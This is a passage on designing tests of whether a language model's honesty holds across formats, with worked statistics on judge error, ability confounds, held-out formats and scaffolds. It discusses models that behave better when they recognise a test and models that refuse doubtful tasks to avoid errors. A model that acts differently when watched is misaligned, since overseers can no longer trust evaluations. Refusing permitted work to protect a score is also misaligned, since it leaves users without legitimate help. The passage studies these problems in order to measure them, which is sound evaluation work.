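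Real results are likely to be mixed. Suppose the JSON cells score 60% after chat training, against 80% in chat, and the reminder raises them to 72% while the documents raise them to 64%. The reminder has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, and the documents have closed 4. If each score comes from 1,000 prompts, the standard error of either rise is a little over 2 points, so the 12-point rise is very unlikely to be chance, but the 4-point rise might be. A further run with both the documents and the reminder would be worthwhile, because a model might need a hint as well as the principle, as some of Gick and Holyoak's readers did.

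### Ability, judges and pressure

A low score in JSON may only mean that the model is bad at JSON. To check this, the tester can tell the model exactly what to do, for instance to leave the year empty if the sources disagree. Suppose the model follows this instruction every time in chat but in only 75% of long JSON records, and that without the instruction it scores 80% for honesty in chat and 60% in long JSON. If its honest answers all come from records it can handle, it was honest in 60 ÷ 75 = 80% of those records, the same rate as in chat, and the whole 20-point gap would be due to ability. It is better to make the tasks easy enough that the model follows the explicit instruction almost perfectly in every format and length, because then no correction is needed.

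The scoring can create a false gap too. Let *p* be the true rate of honest outputs, *s* the share of honest outputs that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of dishonest ones that it wrongly passes. The score that the tester sees is

observed = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the model is honest 80% of the time in both chat and reports, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of dishonest outputs in each. In chat, the judge recognises 95% of honest replies, so the observed score is 77%. In long reports, it misses many of the hedges and recognises only 70% of honest outputs, so the observed score is 57%. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. The same concern applies to the character-training classifier.

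If the tester knows *s* and *f* for each format, the true rate is (observed − f) ÷ (s − f), which gives 80% in both cases. To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to read a sample of outputs in every format and mark them by hand. With 100 honest reports in the sample, the uncertainty in *s* alone would add an error of nearly 6 points to the corrected score, more than the error from the 200 prompts. With 400, it would add about 3 points. A program can check whether a JSON field is empty, but someone still has to decide whether a model passes if it entered 1974 and explained the doubt in a free-text field next to it.

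Testers should count refusals separately from other responses. On one test of scheming, refusals rose from 27% to 37% after Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model for beneficial traits. In cases that the model refused neither before nor after training, the score barely changed, from 0.549 to 0.551. Similarly, a model that declines every data-entry job with a doubtful date will never record a false date, but testers shouldn't report this as evidence that its honesty carries over to JSON.

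Time pressure should also be the same in each format. In an experiment that Croom describes, Darley and Batson sent 40 theology students to give a talk, and on the way each passed a man slumped in an alley. Of those who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. If an email task has to be finished before the engraver closes at five and the chat question has no deadline, the comparison would measure the effect of the deadline as well as the format. The sample was small, but the difference is large enough to make matching the deadlines a sensible precaution.

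### Held-out formats and recognising the test

At least one format should never appear in value training. The model will still have seen that format in pretraining and in training for ability, and it needs that experience to pass the ability check.

Keeping a format out of the training data isn't enough if the developer also uses it to choose a training recipe. If a developer tries ten recipes and picks the one that scores best on emails, emails have still influenced the training. The developer could hold back a fifth format, such as a script for the museum's audio guide, until the recipe is final. That is still only one unseen format, and it may happen to resemble chat. With more money, the developer could repeat the training once for each format, leaving out a different one each time.

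Tests of agentic formats need more than one scaffold, because customers will use their own. Splitting the 200 email prompts between two or more scaffolds would at least reveal a large difference between them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also note that behaviour in some situations may not predict behaviour in others, for instance when a model recognises that it is being tested. Prompts from real use are the best protection against this. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' work, scores rose 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations based on such prompts and about 11.5 points on average on the other 37. Test recognition may explain part of that difference, but the real-use evaluations could equally have had higher starting scores or milder situations, since everyday conversations seldom give a model the chance to do something terrible.

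For the crossed test, a model's ability to recognise tests matters most when it differs between formats. A tester could show the model pairs of prompts in the same format, one staged and one real, and ask which is the test. Guessing would be right half the time. If the model picked out the staged prompt in 90% of the email pairs but only 55% of the chat pairs, its good behaviour in the email cells would be suspect, and the measured loss from chat to email would probably be too small. The tester could rewrite the email prompts until the two rates were similar. Analysing only the prompts that the model classified as real is easier but less reliable, because those may also be the least tempting prompts.
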